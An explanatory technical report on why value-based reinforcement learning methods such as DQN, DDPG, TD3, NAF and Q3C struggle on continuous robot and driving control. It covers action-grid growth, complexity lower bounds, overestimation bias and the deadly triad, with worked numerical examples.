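# Why value-based reinforcement learning rarely works out of the box on continuous robotic and driving tasks

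## What value-based learning does, and what robots and cars ask of it

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to act by trial and error, guided only by a numerical reward. Value-based methods train a function to predict how much reward will follow from each possible action, then choose the action with the highest prediction. Combined with neural networks, these methods became known for their results on Atari video games. When engineers apply the same methods, with their published settings, to walking robots or to steering a car, training often fails or takes very long.

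A walking robot chooses from a continuous range of actions, unlike a program playing an Atari game. In *Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues (2021) taught the four-legged robot ANYmal to cross stairs, slopes and scattered obstacles. ANYmal has twelve motorised joints, three in each leg. Fifty times a second, the control program sends every joint a target angle, which a simple controller converts into motor torque. A joint can take any angle within its range, so each decision is a point in a twelve-dimensional space. An Atari game offers between 4 and 18 joystick and button moves. In *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, the program built by Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013) picked one of these moves on every fourth frame of a 60-frame-per-second video, or 15 times a second. A car has fewer quantities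 to command than a legged robot (steering, throttle, brake), but these are also continuous.

### States, rewards and Q-values

At each time step the program observes a state *s*, takes an action *a*, receives a reward *r* and reaches a new state *s′*. The state should hold everything from the past that helps predict what comes next. ANYmal's state contained the body's velocities, the direction of gravity, the joint angles and speeds, the previous action and 108 measurements of ground height. A single frame of an Atari game does not show which way a ball is moving, so Mnih and colleagues gave their program the last four frames.

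In a video game, the change in score serves as the reward. A walking robot has no score, so an engineer has to write the reward. Rudin and colleagues used a sum of nine weighted terms, including a reward for matching the commanded speed, penalties for high torques and collisions, and a bonus for longer steps.

The program's aim is to maximise the return, the sum of all future rewards with later ones counting for less:

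$$R_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

The discount γ is a number between 0 and 1. Rudin and colleagues set it to 0.99, so a reward 100 steps away keeps about 37 per cent of its weight. Those 100 steps take two seconds for a robot that acts 50 times a second, and would take almost seven seconds at the Atari program's pace.

A policy is any rule that maps states to actions. The Q-function of a policy, Q(*s*, *a*), is the return to expect after taking action *a* in state *s* and following the policy from then on. The best achievable Q-function, written Q\*, satisfies the Bellman equation:

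$$Q^*(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\, r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q^*(s',a') \,\right]$$

The value of an action is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best action available in the next state. The symbol 𝔼 means an average over possible next states, since the same command can lead to a firm step or a slip. An agent that knows Q\* can act optimally without planning, by taking the highest-valued action in every state.

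### One update, with numbers

Q-learning begins with a table of guesses, one for each pair of state and action. After every step, it computes a target from the right-hand side of the equation and moves the old guess a small fraction of the way towards it.

In a game with three buttons, a program learns with a discount of 0.9 and a learning rate of 0.1. Its current guess for the value of pressing left on some screen is 5.0. It presses left, earns 1 point and reaches a new screen, where its table lists 4.0 for left, 7.0 for right and 6.0 for fire. The target uses the highest of these values, so it is 1 + 0.9 × 7.0 = 7.3. The new guess for pressing left on the first screen is 5.0 + 0.1 × (7.3 − 5.0) = 5.23.

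Only the 1 point in this calculation came from the game. The 7.0 is another guess from the same table, and training towards a target that contains the learner's own prediction is called bootstrapping. Suppose the true value of "right" was only 5.0 and the other two entries were correct. The best action on the new screen would then have been fire, at 6.0, and a correct table would have given a target of 1 + 0.9 × 6.0 = 6.4 and a new guess of 5.14. Such errors do not simply average out, because taking the maximum favours guesses that are too high, which is called overestimation bias.

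Value-based learning takes a maximum over actions in two places, as Korkmaz, Bhuwania and colleagues (2025) point out in *Actor-Free Continuous Control via Structurally Maximizable Q-Functions*. To act, the program must find the highest-valued action in the current state. To learn, it must find the value of the best action in the next state, which is part of the training target. With three buttons to choose from, each maximum requires comparing only three numbers.

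The quadruped has no list of actions to compare. Its Q-values form a surface over twelve dimensions, and the program has to find the highest point. In the lecture notes *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics*, Lee (2026) describes this as an optimisation problem in itself. The Atari program of Mnih and colleagues trained on 32 stored experiences for every action it took, which makes 33 maximisations per step. At 50 steps a second, the same method would require 1,650 searches of a twelve-dimensional surface for each second of walking. Using a grid with only three settings per joint would still leave more than half a million combinations to compare in each search.

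### DQN: a network in place of the table

A table also can't handle the states, because a program will never receive the same camera image or set of joint angles twice. *Bridging Control, Inference, Transport, and Thermodynamics* (2026) gives this as the reason the field moved from tables to deep networks. The deep Q-network (DQN) of Mnih and colleagues takes the screen as input and outputs the Q-values of all actions in a single pass, so finding the maximum takes almost no extra compute.

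Two devices keep training stable: a replay buffer and a target network. The replay buffer stores past experience, one million frames in the 2013 program, and each training step samples from it at random. Because successive frames are very similar, random sampling makes the training data less correlated. The buffer also lets the network learn from each experience many times. A method that can learn from actions chosen by an older version of itself is called off-policy. The target network is a second copy of the Q-network that changes more slowly and supplies the value of the next state. Without it, every update to the Q-network would also shift the target it is trained to match. DQN added the target network in its 2015 version.

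The 2013 program beat all earlier learning methods on six of seven games and a human expert on three. It used the same settings for every game, except that it skipped a different number of frames in Space Invaders.

### DDPG, TD3 and SAC: a network that proposes the action

Lillicrap, Hunt and colleagues (2015), in *Continuous Control with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, judged a fresh search at every time step too slow to be practical with large networks. Their algorithm, DDPG, trains a second network to do the searching. This network, the actor, maps a state directly to an action. The Q-network, now called the critic, takes a state and an action and returns one number. Because the critic is differentiable, it also yields a slope: whether a slightly larger knee angle would raise the predicted return, and by how much. Training nudges the actor's weights up that slope. The actor then serves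 in both places where Q-learning needs a maximum. The robot executes the actor's proposal plus some random noise for exploration, and the training target uses the critic's value for the actor's proposal in the next state:

$$y = r + \gamma\, Q'(s', \mu'(s'))$$

Here μ is the actor, and the primes on Q and μ mark slow-moving target copies. DDPG keeps DQN's replay buffer as well.

DDPG solved more than 20 simulated physics tasks with one set of hyperparameters (the settings an engineer fixes before training, such as the learning rate). In the racing simulator Torcs, with different exploration noise, some training runs produced a policy that could complete a lap, but others with the same settings never learned to drive sensibly.

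*Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods* (Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger, 2018) introduced TD3, which adds three fixes to DDPG. TD3 trains two critics and uses the lower of their two estimates in the training target. It updates the actor less often than the critics, so that the value estimates have time to settle before the actor is optimized against them. It also adds a little noise to the action used in the target, which pushes the critics to give similar actions similar values. TD3 outperformed the methods it was compared with on seven simulated control tasks.

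Soft actor-critic, or SAC, first appeared in *Soft Actor-Critic* (2018). Its actor outputs a probability distribution over actions and is trained to maximize reward plus a bonus for entropy, a measure of how random its choices are. The actor therefore keeps trying different actions until the critic estimates that some are clearly better. A coefficient called the temperature sets the size of the bonus, and a poorly chosen temperature could ruin performance. *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications* (Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues, 2018) introduced a version that adjusts the temperature automatically and applied it to a real quadruped and a real robotic hand.

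### PPO: the on-policy contrast

Most robots that learn to walk in simulation today are trained with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which has no Q-function. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced the method, which adjusts the policy directly. PPO runs the current policy for a while and estimates each action's advantage, meaning how much better the outcome was than expected. It then makes actions with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. A clip in the objective keeps each round of changes small. With the usual setting of 0.2, the objective stops increasing once the new policy makes an action that went well more than 1.2 times as likely as before. On seven simulated robot tasks, scored so that random behaviour gets 0 and the best result gets 1, the method averaged 0.82 with the clip and −0.39 without it.

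PPO has a critic, but it estimates the value of states rather than individual actions, so neither acting nor learning requires a maximum over actions. However, PPO needs a lot of data because it is on-policy, so it discards each batch of experience after a few passes and collects a new one.

### Two uses of the word "value-based"

Researchers disagree about which methods count as value-based. Korkmaz and colleagues contrast value-based methods with actor-critic ones, and Bista's textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists the two separately. In *Value-Based Deep RL Scales Predictably* (2025), Rybkin, Nauman and colleagues use the term for any method that trains a value function by bootstrapping, and their main examples are the actor-critic method SAC and two related methods. *Compute-Optimal Scaling for Value-Based Deep RL* (2025) also applies the term to methods built on SAC.

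From here on, this report uses "value-based" in the broad sense, for any method that learns a Q-function and seeks actions with high Q-values, with or without an actor. The narrow sense is less useful for asking why these methods struggle on robots, because plain DQN cannot produce continuous actions and the answer would be nearly trivial. DDPG, TD3 and SAC use bootstrapped targets as DQN does, and they train their actors to maximize a learned critic, so the actors can be no better than the critics. Haarnoja and colleagues note that DDPG is both an actor-critic method and a form of approximate Q-learning.

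### "Out of the box", and thousands of robots at once

A method works out of the box if it succeeds with its published default settings on the task as given, without tuning, added rewards or demonstrations. DQN came close on Atari, although Mnih and colleagues reduced every reward to +1, 0 or −1 during training. DDPG seemed to work out of the box in simulation, but three years later Haarnoja and colleagues described it as "extremely difficult to stabilize" and sensitive to its settings. Both reports can be true, because defaults that suit twenty tasks from one laboratory may still fail on another laboratory's robot.

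PPO also needs tuning to work on a robot. Rudin and colleagues wrote nine reward terms, tuned their weights until the gait was fit for the real machine, and gradually made the terrain harder as the robots improved. Lee recommends PPO as a practical default for robotics but warns that training is not "plug-and-play". A fair comparison therefore has to give value-based methods and PPO the same help.

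The choice between PPO and methods that reuse data also depends on how the data is collected. In massively parallel simulation, one graphics processor simulates thousands of robots at once. Rudin and colleagues ran 4,096 copies of the ANYmal robot, collected 24 steps from each between updates, and made 1,500 updates in under 20 minutes. That is about 147 million steps, or 34 days of continuous walking for a single robot. Comparable learned controllers for legged robots had taken between 12 and 120 hours to train. When new experience is this quick to collect, PPO's inefficient use of data matters much less, and so does the main advantage of replay buffers. On a physical robot, where every step takes real time, methods that reuse data regain the advantage.

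### Four complaints

The first objection people raise is that when continuous states and actions are divided into a grid, the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. This applies to DQN and its descendants. Methods with an actor avoid the grid over actions but have other drawbacks.

A second complaint, sensitivity to noise, conflates two problems. The first is noise in the world, which any learning method has to handle. To reflect conditions on real hardware, Rudin and colleagues trained with errors of up to 1.5 radians per second in the measured joint speeds and gave the robots a random push every ten seconds. The second is error in the Q-values themselves, which bootstrapping passes from state to state.

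Critics also say that value-based methods succeed on robots only with a carefully shaped reward or other prior knowledge, such as demonstrations. A sparse reward, given only on success, gives the robot nothing to learn from until it succeeds by accident. Shaping adds rewards for progress. Lee recommends it for tasks where success is rare, but cautions that a badly chosen term can let the robot earn a high return without completing the task. Again, PPO needs the same help, so it is unclear whether value-based methods need more of it.

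The last complaint is training time. According to Haarnoja and colleagues, even fairly simple tasks can take millions of steps. At 50 steps per second, one million steps is about five and a half hours of motion, not counting the time spent picking the robot up after falls.

Different kinds of evidence bear on these complaints. A mathematical argument shows what must happen under its assumptions, but not how often real tasks meet them. Simulation experiments can change one thing at a time, so they are the best source on causes, though only within the simulated world. Audits and surveys of reward design can reveal how much human knowledge went into a reported success. Trials on real robots and cars settle whether a method works at all, but they usually change many things at once, so it is seldom clear which change was responsible for a success.

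## How grids over states and actions grow, and what replaces the search for the best action

To use DQN on a robot, an engineer can divide each joint's range into bins and list every combination, but the list grows quickly with the number of joints. Lillicrap and colleagues gave the example of a system with seven degrees of freedom, like a human arm. With only three settings per joint (full torque one way, no torque, full torque the other way), the list has 3⁷ = 2,187 entries.

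A simulated humanoid, a common test task, has 17 torques to control. Dividing each into 33 bins gives 33¹⁷ possible actions, or about 6.5 × 10²⁵. A computer that rated a billion actions per second would need two billion years to find the best one at a single time step. A car with steering and acceleration has only 33² = 1,089 possible actions at the same resolution, and a network can output that many values in one pass. So the size of the action grid alone cannot explain why value-based methods struggle with driving.

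The number of states grows in the same way. A robot with twelve joints has at least 24 state variables, an angle and a speed for each joint, and ten bins per variable make 10²⁴ cells. Even at the pace of Rudin and colleagues' massively parallel simulation, visiting every cell once would take roughly 250 billion years. DQN learned to play Atari games even though a grid over its input, the thousands of pixels in four game frames, would be far larger. It could do so because a neural network generalises from the states in its training data to similar ones instead of storing one value per cell. The difficulty of a task depends on how well the network generalises.

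Using more bins makes control smoother but leaves more values to learn. Suppose a car's steering runs from −30 to +30 degrees. With three bins, the car can follow a gentle 2-degree bend only by jerking between 0 and 30 degrees. With 33 bins, the settings are 1.9 degrees apart and the ride is much smoother. But going from 3 bins to 33 makes the list of actions 121 times longer for the car and 5 × 10¹⁷ times longer for the humanoid. Some methods avoid this multiplication by learning a separate value for each action dimension. Lillicrap and colleagues added that a plain list discards the structure of the action range. It doesn't show that 1.9 degrees is next to 3.8 degrees, so the network has to learn from data that the two are similar.

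### The worst case

A grid is only one way to handle a continuous problem, and a cleverer algorithm might need far less work. Chow and Tsitsiklis (1989), in *The Complexity of Dynamic Programming*, proved that in the worst case no algorithm does. Their problems have *n* state dimensions and *m* action dimensions. Costs and transition probabilities are Lipschitz continuous, meaning that they change no faster than a fixed rate as the state or action changes. An algorithm may query the cost of any action in any state, and the probability density of any transition. It must then compute the value of every state to within an error ε. With discount γ, the number of queries has to grow at least as fast as

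$$\left(\frac{1}{(1-\gamma)\,\varepsilon}\right)^{2n+m}$$

The state counts twice in the exponent because every transition has a current state and a next one. A pendulum with two state variables and one torque has an exponent of 5, so halving the permitted error multiplies the work by 32. With 24 state variables and twelve joints, the exponent is 60, and halving the error multiplies the work by about 10¹⁸. Raising the discount from 0.99 to 0.995 increases the work by the same factor. Chow and Tsitsiklis (1988) explained in *An Optimal Multigrid Algorithm for Continuous State Discrete Time Stochastic Control* that a discount closer to 1 amplifies the grid's error, so the grid must be finer.

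The proof is an adversary argument. If all combinations of state, action and next state are divided into small cells, an algorithm that makes too few queries leaves most cells unqueried. In those cells only, the adversary shifts a little probability from worse next states to better ones. The answers to the algorithm's queries don't change, so it gives the same output for the original problem and the altered one. But the small changes add up over the horizon until the true values of the two problems differ by more than 2ε, so the output must be off by more than ε for at least one of them.

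This bound covers computing the value function, whereas a robot needs only a good policy. The 1989 paper claimed that the bound extends to policies, but Chow and Tsitsiklis (2007), in *Errata "The Complexity of Dynamic Programming"*, withdrew the argument as insufficient, though they still thought the claim "most likely to be true". They also expected a lower exponent for smoother problems. The scaling is similar when an algorithm must learn from samples, without exact answers to its queries. According to *Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Low-Rank Matrix Estimation* (2020), learning a Lipschitz Q-function takes on the order of 1/ε^(*n*+*m*+2) samples, an exponent of 38 for the twelve-jointed robot.

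Even a good description of the problem may not remove the difficulty. *Exponential Lower Bounds for Planning in MDPs With Linearly-Realizable Optimal Action-Value Functions* (Weisz, Amortila and Szepesvári, 2020) studies a favourable case in which each pair of state and action comes with *d* known numbers, called features, and the optimal Q-value is a weighted sum of them. Only the *d* weights are unknown, and the planner can query a simulator at any state and action. Even so, every reliable planner needs a number of queries exponential in *d* or in the horizon, whichever is smaller.

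Their construction gives each state a huge number of actions whose features are almost unrelated. One action is best, and trying the others reveals almost nothing about which one it is. By the last step, the advantage of the best action is exponentially small and is hidden by randomness in the rewards. The analogy to robots is loose, because a robot also has a huge number of actions but two nearly equal torques usually have nearly equal effects. Weisz and colleagues also list conditions under which the number of samples needed becomes polynomial, such as when the features can represent the Q-function of every policy or when rewards and transitions are deterministic.

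*On the Expressivity of Neural Networks for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) constructs problems that are hard for Q-learning in particular. In these problems, a Q-learning algorithm needs an exponentially large network to find a near-optimal policy. It also needs exponentially many samples, even if an oracle supplies the correct Q-value for every state and action it tries.

### What a network can exploit

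These lower bounds hold for the hardest problem in a class, so a network can do better only if real tasks have structure that the hardest problems lack. *Beyond the Independence Assumption* (Halgryn, Meylahn and colleagues, 2026) lists several kinds of such structure. The Q-function might depend on only a few state variables, or be a chain of simple functions that each take a few inputs. The states that occur might also lie near a surface of much lower dimension than the full state space.

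For a version of DQN with such structure, they proved that the samples needed for an error ε grow as

$$\varepsilon^{-2(s+d)/s}$$

Here *d* is the intrinsic dimension of the hardest component of the function, and *s* measures its smoothness. The number of state variables does not appear in the exponent. With *s* = 1, halving the error multiplies the required data by about 10¹⁵ when *d* = 24 and by 1,024 when *d* = 4. However, the theorem assumes a finite list of actions, and its error bound contains a factor equal to the square root of the number of actions. That factor is 33 for the car and about 8 × 10¹² for the humanoid. The theorem also assumes that the stored experience comes from one fixed behaviour, but a robot's behaviour changes as it learns.

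There is some evidence that robots have low-dimensional structure. *Geometry of Neural Reinforcement Learning in Continuous State and Action Spaces* (Tiwari, Gottesman and Konidaris, 2025) proves that the states a learning agent can reach lie on a surface whose dimension grows at most in proportion to the number of action dimensions, however many variables describe the state. The paper's estimates in four simulated control tasks agreed with this bound. The proof assumes deterministic physics and a very wide two-layer policy network, so it does not cover a robot that receives random pushes. *Sample Complexity of Neural Policy Mirror Descent for Policy Optimization* (2023) suggests that deep reinforcement learning may work partly because neural networks can adapt to such structure.

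Splitting a problem into smaller ones that evolve almost independently also helps. Lu, Shi and colleagues (2024) proved in *Overcoming the Curse of Dimensionality in Reinforcement Learning Through Approximate Factorization* that this can exponentially reduce the dependence on the problem's size. If a quadruped's four legs moved independently, each would have six joint variables, and four small grids would hold 4 × 10⁶ cells instead of 10²⁴. But the legs share a body, so the split is at best approximate.

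*Deep neural networks can provably solve Bellman equations for Markov decision processes* (Jentzen, Kleinberg and Kruse, 2025) proves that if small networks can approximate the rewards and the dynamics, then a network whose size grows only polynomially with the state dimension can approximate the Q-function. The proof shows that suitable weights exist, but training may not find them. The theorem also requires that nearby states move apart by no more than about 1 per cent per step when the discount is 0.99. Walking can violate this condition, because one of two almost identical steps may land on a stair while the other misses its edge.

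Halgryn et al. and Jentzen et al. both assume a finite list of actions. Their results show how a network might handle many state variables, but not how to find the best of infinitely many actions.

### An actor that climbs the critic's slope

DDPG avoids the search by training its actor on the critic's slope. The chain rule turns the slope along each action dimension into a change in the actor's weights θ that should raise the expected return *J*:

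$$\nabla_\theta J \approx \mathbb{E}\left[\nabla_a Q(s,a)\big|_{a=\mu(s)}\;\nabla_\theta\,\mu(s)\right]$$

One backward pass through the critic gives the slope of its value estimate along all 17 of a humanoid's action dimensions, so the amount of computation barely depends on the number of joints. But these slopes are valid only at the proposed action.

Suppose a car approaches an obstacle and can steer by any amount *a* from −1 (full left) to 1 (full right). The critic's values are

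$$Q(a) = \max\left\{\,6 - 20(a+0.5)^2,\;\; 10 - 25(a-0.6)^2\,\right\}$$

Passing on the left, at *a* = −0.5, is worth 6. Passing on the right, at *a* = 0.6, is worth 10. Driving straight is worth 1.

If the actor starts at −0.2, the slope is −40 × 0.3 = −12, so the value rises to the left. With a step size of 0.01, the actor moves to −0.32, then −0.39, then −0.44, and settles at −0.5 with a value of 6. If it starts at 0.1, where the slope is +25, the same rule takes it to 0.6 and a value of 10. A grid of nine evenly spaced settings includes 0.5, which has a value of 9.75, so with a single action dimension a modest grid does better than the actor that starts at −0.2.

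Exploration noise is unlikely to move this actor off the lower peak. With a typical standard deviation of 0.1, the noise would produce a steering command to the right of zero about once in 3.5 million steps. In real training, an actor may still drift off that peak, because the critic keeps changing and the actor shares its weights across states.

The mistake also enters the training target. Q-learning would use 10 as the value of this state, whereas DDPG uses 6, the value of the action the actor proposes. The critic therefore learns the value of the actor's behaviour, which can be much lower than the value of the best possible behaviour.

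### Sampling and refitting

The cross-entropy method searches for a good action without using an actor or a slope. It draws a batch of random actions from a bell curve, scores them with the critic, keeps the best few, fits a new bell curve to those and repeats. In the steering example, suppose the first batch is −0.9, −0.6, −0.4, −0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.7 and 0.9. The best three are 0.7 (value 9.75), 0.4 (9.0) and 0.9 (7.75). The next curve is centred at 0.67 with a standard deviation of about 0.2, so the second batch clusters around the higher peak.

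A grasping system trained on real robots chose its actions this way. The method is slow because every decision and every training target requires many passes through the critic. It can also miss a narrow peak, or average good actions from two peaks and centre the next curve on the lower-value actions between them.

Korkmaz and colleagues note that sampling becomes less efficient as the number of action dimensions grows. In the steering example, the actions around the right-hand peak that are better than every left-hand action cover 40 per cent of the range. If a robot with twelve joints needed every joint to be in a region covering 40 per cent of its range at once, only about one in 60,000 uniformly random actions would qualify.

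### A Q-function with a single peak

Another option is to restrict the Q-function so that its maximum is known in advance. Gu, Lillicrap and colleagues (2016), in *Continuous Deep Q-Learning with Model-based Acceleration*, did this with normalized advantage functions, or NAF. For each state, a network outputs a value *V*(*s*), an action μ(*s*) and a matrix *P*(*s*), which together define

$$Q(s,a) = V(s) - \tfrac{1}{2}\,(a-\mu(s))^{\top} P(s)\,(a-\mu(s))$$

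The network builds *P* so that the subtracted term is zero at *a* = μ(*s*) and positive everywhere else. The best action is therefore μ(*s*), its value is *V*(*s*), and the training target is *r* + γ*V*(*s′*). NAF needs no search and no separate actor, and on a set of simulated robot tasks it learned faster and better than actor-critic methods.

In exchange, the Q-function must be an upside-down bowl in every state. Gu and colleagues acknowledge that this form is more restrictive than a general network. In the steering example, the best-fitting bowl over the whole range peaks at *a* = 1, the right-hand edge, where the true value is only 6. If most of the data came from near one peak, the bowl would fit that peak well and the other poorly.

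### Control points

Q3C, introduced by Korkmaz and colleagues, allows many peaks and still makes the maximum easy to find. One network proposes a set of *N* actions for the current state, called control points, and another rates each of them. The Q-value of any other action is a weighted average of these ratings:

$$Q(s,a) = \frac{\sum_i \hat{Q}_i\, w_i}{\sum_i w_i}, \qquad w_i = \frac{1}{|a-\hat{a}_i|^2 + c\,(\hat{Q}_{\max}-\hat{Q}_i)}$$

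Here *â*ᵢ is a control point, *Q̂*ᵢ its rating and *c* a smoothing constant. A weighted average cannot exceed the highest rating. At the best control point, both terms in the denominator of its weight are zero, so its weight dominates the average and the Q-value there equals its rating. The program can therefore find the maximum by comparing *N* numbers, as DQN does. An extra term in the training loss pushes the control points apart, because otherwise they tend to bunch at the edges of the action range.

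The idea dates from 1993, but earlier attempts to combine it with deep networks performed poorly. Korkmaz and colleagues tested their version against TD3 and NAF on standard simulated robots. They also built restricted tasks in which only actions inside certain spheres have any effect, which creates many separate peaks. These are average final scores over ten training runs:

| Task (action dimensions) | TD3 | NAF | Q3C |
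|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper (3) | 3,113 | 501 | 3,206 |
| HalfCheetah (6) | 9,985 | 3,532 | 9,469 |
| Walker2d (6) | 4,771 | 2,180 | 3,977 |
| Ant (8) | 5,168 | −18 | 3,698 |
| Restricted inverted pendulum (1) | 783 | 910 | 1,000 |
| Restricted Hopper (3) | 1,407 | 462 | 1,974 |
| Restricted HalfCheetah (6) | 2,277 | 4,867 | 4,358 |

On the standard tasks, TD3 matched or beat Q3C, so getting stuck on local peaks does not seem to be the actor's main obstacle there. On the restricted tasks, TD3 fell behind, which is consistent with the steering example. But the restricted scores varied widely between runs, and the gap on the restricted Hopper was smaller than that spread. NAF scored highest on the restricted HalfCheetah, which suggests that a value function with a single peak is sometimes enough.

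Q3C is somewhat slower on easy tasks. It took 58 minutes to reach a good score on Hopper, compared with 33 for TD3. On the restricted HalfCheetah, PPO reached the target score in one hour, while Q3C took four.

The number of control points is another compromise. Korkmaz and colleagues proved that control points can approximate any continuous Q-function, but the proof needs enough points to put one close to every action. For a simulated hand with 26 action dimensions, even three points per dimension would mean 3²⁶, or about 2.5 trillion, points. Q3C matched TD3 on the hand with 70 points, so the Q-function must have been simpler than the worst case. Q3C also did not work out of the box. Korkmaz and colleagues tuned the learning rate, the number of points, the strength of the separation term and the smoothing constant for individual tasks.

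## How small errors in Q-values grow

Even a program that could instantly find the action with the highest Q-value would choose badly if the Q-values were wrong, and learned values always contain some error. Taking the maximum turns these errors into overestimation bias.

### How far the maximum overshoots

Thrun and Schwartz (1993), in *Issues in Using Function Approximation for Reinforcement Learning*, calculated how large this bias can be. Suppose *n* actions in some state have the same true value, and each estimate is off by an independent random amount, spread evenly between −*e* and *e*. Every estimate is then correct on average, but the highest one is not. If *n* points fall at random on a line, they split it into *n* + 1 gaps of equal average length, so the highest point lies on average one gap below the top. Here the line is 2*e* long, and the expected error of the highest estimate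 is

$$e - \frac{2e}{n+1} = e\,\frac{n-1}{n+1}$$

With 3 actions, the maximum is too high by half of *e*. With the 2,187 combinations of the seven-jointed arm, it is too high by 0.999*e*, almost the largest error possible.

The bias is largest when all actions have equal value. If the best action's value exceeds all others by more than 2*e*, it always has the highest estimate and the bias disappears. Thrun and Schwartz therefore expected little overestimation in board games, where few moves are good, and a lot in navigation, where many movements lead to equally good places. Walking and driving are more like navigation, since a steering angle of 2 degrees is usually about as good as one of 2.1.

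However, the formula exaggerates the effect of a fine grid. A network tends to make nearly the same error for neighbouring torques, so 2,187 actions behave like far fewer independent ones. Thrun and Schwartz acknowledged that real errors are not independent and that this is hard to quantify.

### How bootstrapping multiplies the bias

Let *b* be the amount by which the maximum overshoots in a typical state. The training target contains the discounted maximum for the next state, so it is too high by γ*b*. Once the network has learned this target, its values are too high even before the next maximum adds a new overshoot. If *x* is the excess when training settles, then *x* = γ(*b* + *x*), which gives

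$$x = \frac{\gamma b}{1-\gamma}$$

At a discount of 0.99, the excess is 0.99*b* after one round of updates, 1.97*b* after two and about 63*b* after a hundred, and it approaches 99*b* with further updates.

Overestimating every Q-value by the same amount does no harm. If two actions are worth 10 and 9 and the critic rates both 5 points too high, the better action still ranks first, at 15 to 14. But if the critic overestimates the better action by 0.5 and the other by 2, it rates them 10.5 and 11, and the robot picks the wrong one. The overestimates are unlikely to be equal, because their size depends on how many actions are nearly tied in each state and how much training data the network has there.

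Even a constant overestimate *b* can mislead a robot that must reach a goal. Suppose the only reward is 1 point on arrival and the discount is 0.99. The final action is worth 1, and the action before it should be worth 0.99. The overestimate raises that earlier value to 0.99 × (1 + *b*), which is more than 1 if *b* exceeds about 0.0101, or just over 1 per cent of the reward. Being farther from the goal then looks better than being close to it.

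Thrun and Schwartz tested how Q-value errors grow, using a simulated robot that had five possible movements and had to reach a goal without hitting an obstacle. At a discount factor of 0.98, learning failed completely. With one type of network, the learned values often exceeded their targets by 10 or more, although no return could be higher than 1. A lower discount factor limits the build-up of errors but makes the robot give little weight to distant rewards. At 0.9, a reward 100 steps away keeps only 0.003 per cent of its weight.

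Fujimoto and colleagues derived a more general version of this result, in which a critic's estimate equals the expected return minus the discounted sum of the remaining training errors in all later states and actions. Errors far in the future therefore also affect the estimate. Simulation experiments have since measured this accumulation on tasks of increasing length.

### Why an actor makes it worse

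DDPG and its successors are also prone to this bias, even though they never compare a list of actions. Fujimoto and colleagues proved this by comparing two small updates to the same actor, the first along the slope of the critic and the second along the slope of the true Q-function. The critic's estimate for the first updated actor is at least as high as its estimate for the second, but the first actor's true value is at most equal to the second's. So if the critic does not underestimate the second actor's value, it must overestimate the first's.

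In the steering example, passing the obstacle on the right has a true value of 10 − 25(*a* − 0.6)², which peaks at *a* = 0.6. If the critic's estimate contains an extra 2(*a* − 0.6), it is still correct at *a* = 0.6, and its errors on either side cancel out. But the actor moves to 0.64, where the critic's estimate is 10.04 and the true value is 9.96, an overestimate of 0.08.

If a humanoid's critic had the same small slope error along each of its 17 action dimensions, the resulting overestimates would add up to 1.36. If they recurred in every state, bootstrapping at a discount of 0.99 would increase the overestimate to about 135. It may stay smaller in real training, because the robot tries the overrated action and the rewards it receives pull the estimate down. But Fujimoto and colleagues warn of a feedback loop in which a poor critic rates poor actions highly and so trains the actor to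 prefer them.

"Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods" compared the Q-values estimated by DDPG's critic with the average return over 1,000 episodes on two simulated robots, Hopper and Walker2d. The estimates were clearly too high. In another experiment on Hopper, without a slow-moving target network, the critic's values fluctuated but settled when the policy was fixed, and diverged when the actor kept learning from the critic. This suggests that the actor's updates caused the divergence.

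### Noise in the world and error in the network

Random variation in rewards and transitions can make Q-values too high even without a neural network. *Double Q-learning* (van Hasselt, 2010) traced ordinary Q-learning's poor performance in some random environments to this overestimation. If the same torque sometimes gives a firm step and sometimes a slip, an estimate based on a few tries may be too high by chance. This error shrinks with more data, and averaging 100 independent outcomes cuts its typical size to a tenth of that for a single outcome.

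The network's own error can arise even in an environment with no randomness, as in Thrun and Schwartz's analysis. It comes from limited capacity, unfinished training and generalisation between states, and more data of the same kind may not remove it. Thrun and Schwartz noted that methods that store every example can in principle reduce their error to zero, while a network of fixed size will usually have some error left.

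Both kinds of error make the training target noisy. *Pseudo-Quantized Actor-Critic Algorithm for Robustness to Noisy Temporal Difference Error* (Kobayashi, 2026) proposes a learning rule that largely ignores targets very far from the current estimate, on the assumption that such a gap is probably noise. In simulated robot tasks, the method learned stably when Kobayashi added noise to the rewards or weakened the usual stabilising techniques. But a robot's first success at a hard task also produces a large gap, so the rule could discard some of the information from that success.

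### The deadly triad

Values can also grow out of control when the update takes no maximum. Sutton and Barto's textbook calls the combination of function approximation (where one set of weights produces the values of many states), bootstrapping and off-policy data the "deadly triad". *Deep Reinforcement Learning and the Deadly Triad* (van Hasselt, Doron and colleagues, 2018) illustrates the danger with an example from Tsitsiklis and Van Roy (1997).

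State A leads to state B and every reward is zero, so both true values are zero. The "network" has a single weight *w*, and it estimates the value of A as *w* and the value of B as 2*w*. Suppose that *w* starts at 1, the discount is 0.99 and the learning rate is 0.1. Training on the step from A to B gives a target of 0.99 × 2 = 1.98 for A, whose estimate is 1. The update moves *w* to 1.098. But this also raises the estimate for B to 2.196 and the next target for A to 2.17, so the gap has grown from 0.98 to 1.08. In general, with learning rate α,

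$$\Delta w = \alpha\,(2\gamma w - w) = \alpha\,(2\gamma - 1)\,w$$

For any discount above 0.5, each update pushes *w* further from zero. After 100 updates in this example, it is about 11,500.

Removing any one part of the triad stops the growth. If the values were stored in a table, training A would not change B's value. Without bootstrapping, the target would be the actual return, which is zero. With on-policy data, the program would also train on B as often as it visits B, and these updates would pull *w* back down. A target network only slows the growth. If A's value reaches its target between refreshes, *w* is multiplied by 1.98 at every refresh.

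An off-policy robot controller has all three elements. The action that the actor now proposes in the next state corresponds to state B. The training target depends on that action's value, but the replay buffer may contain few examples of the action.

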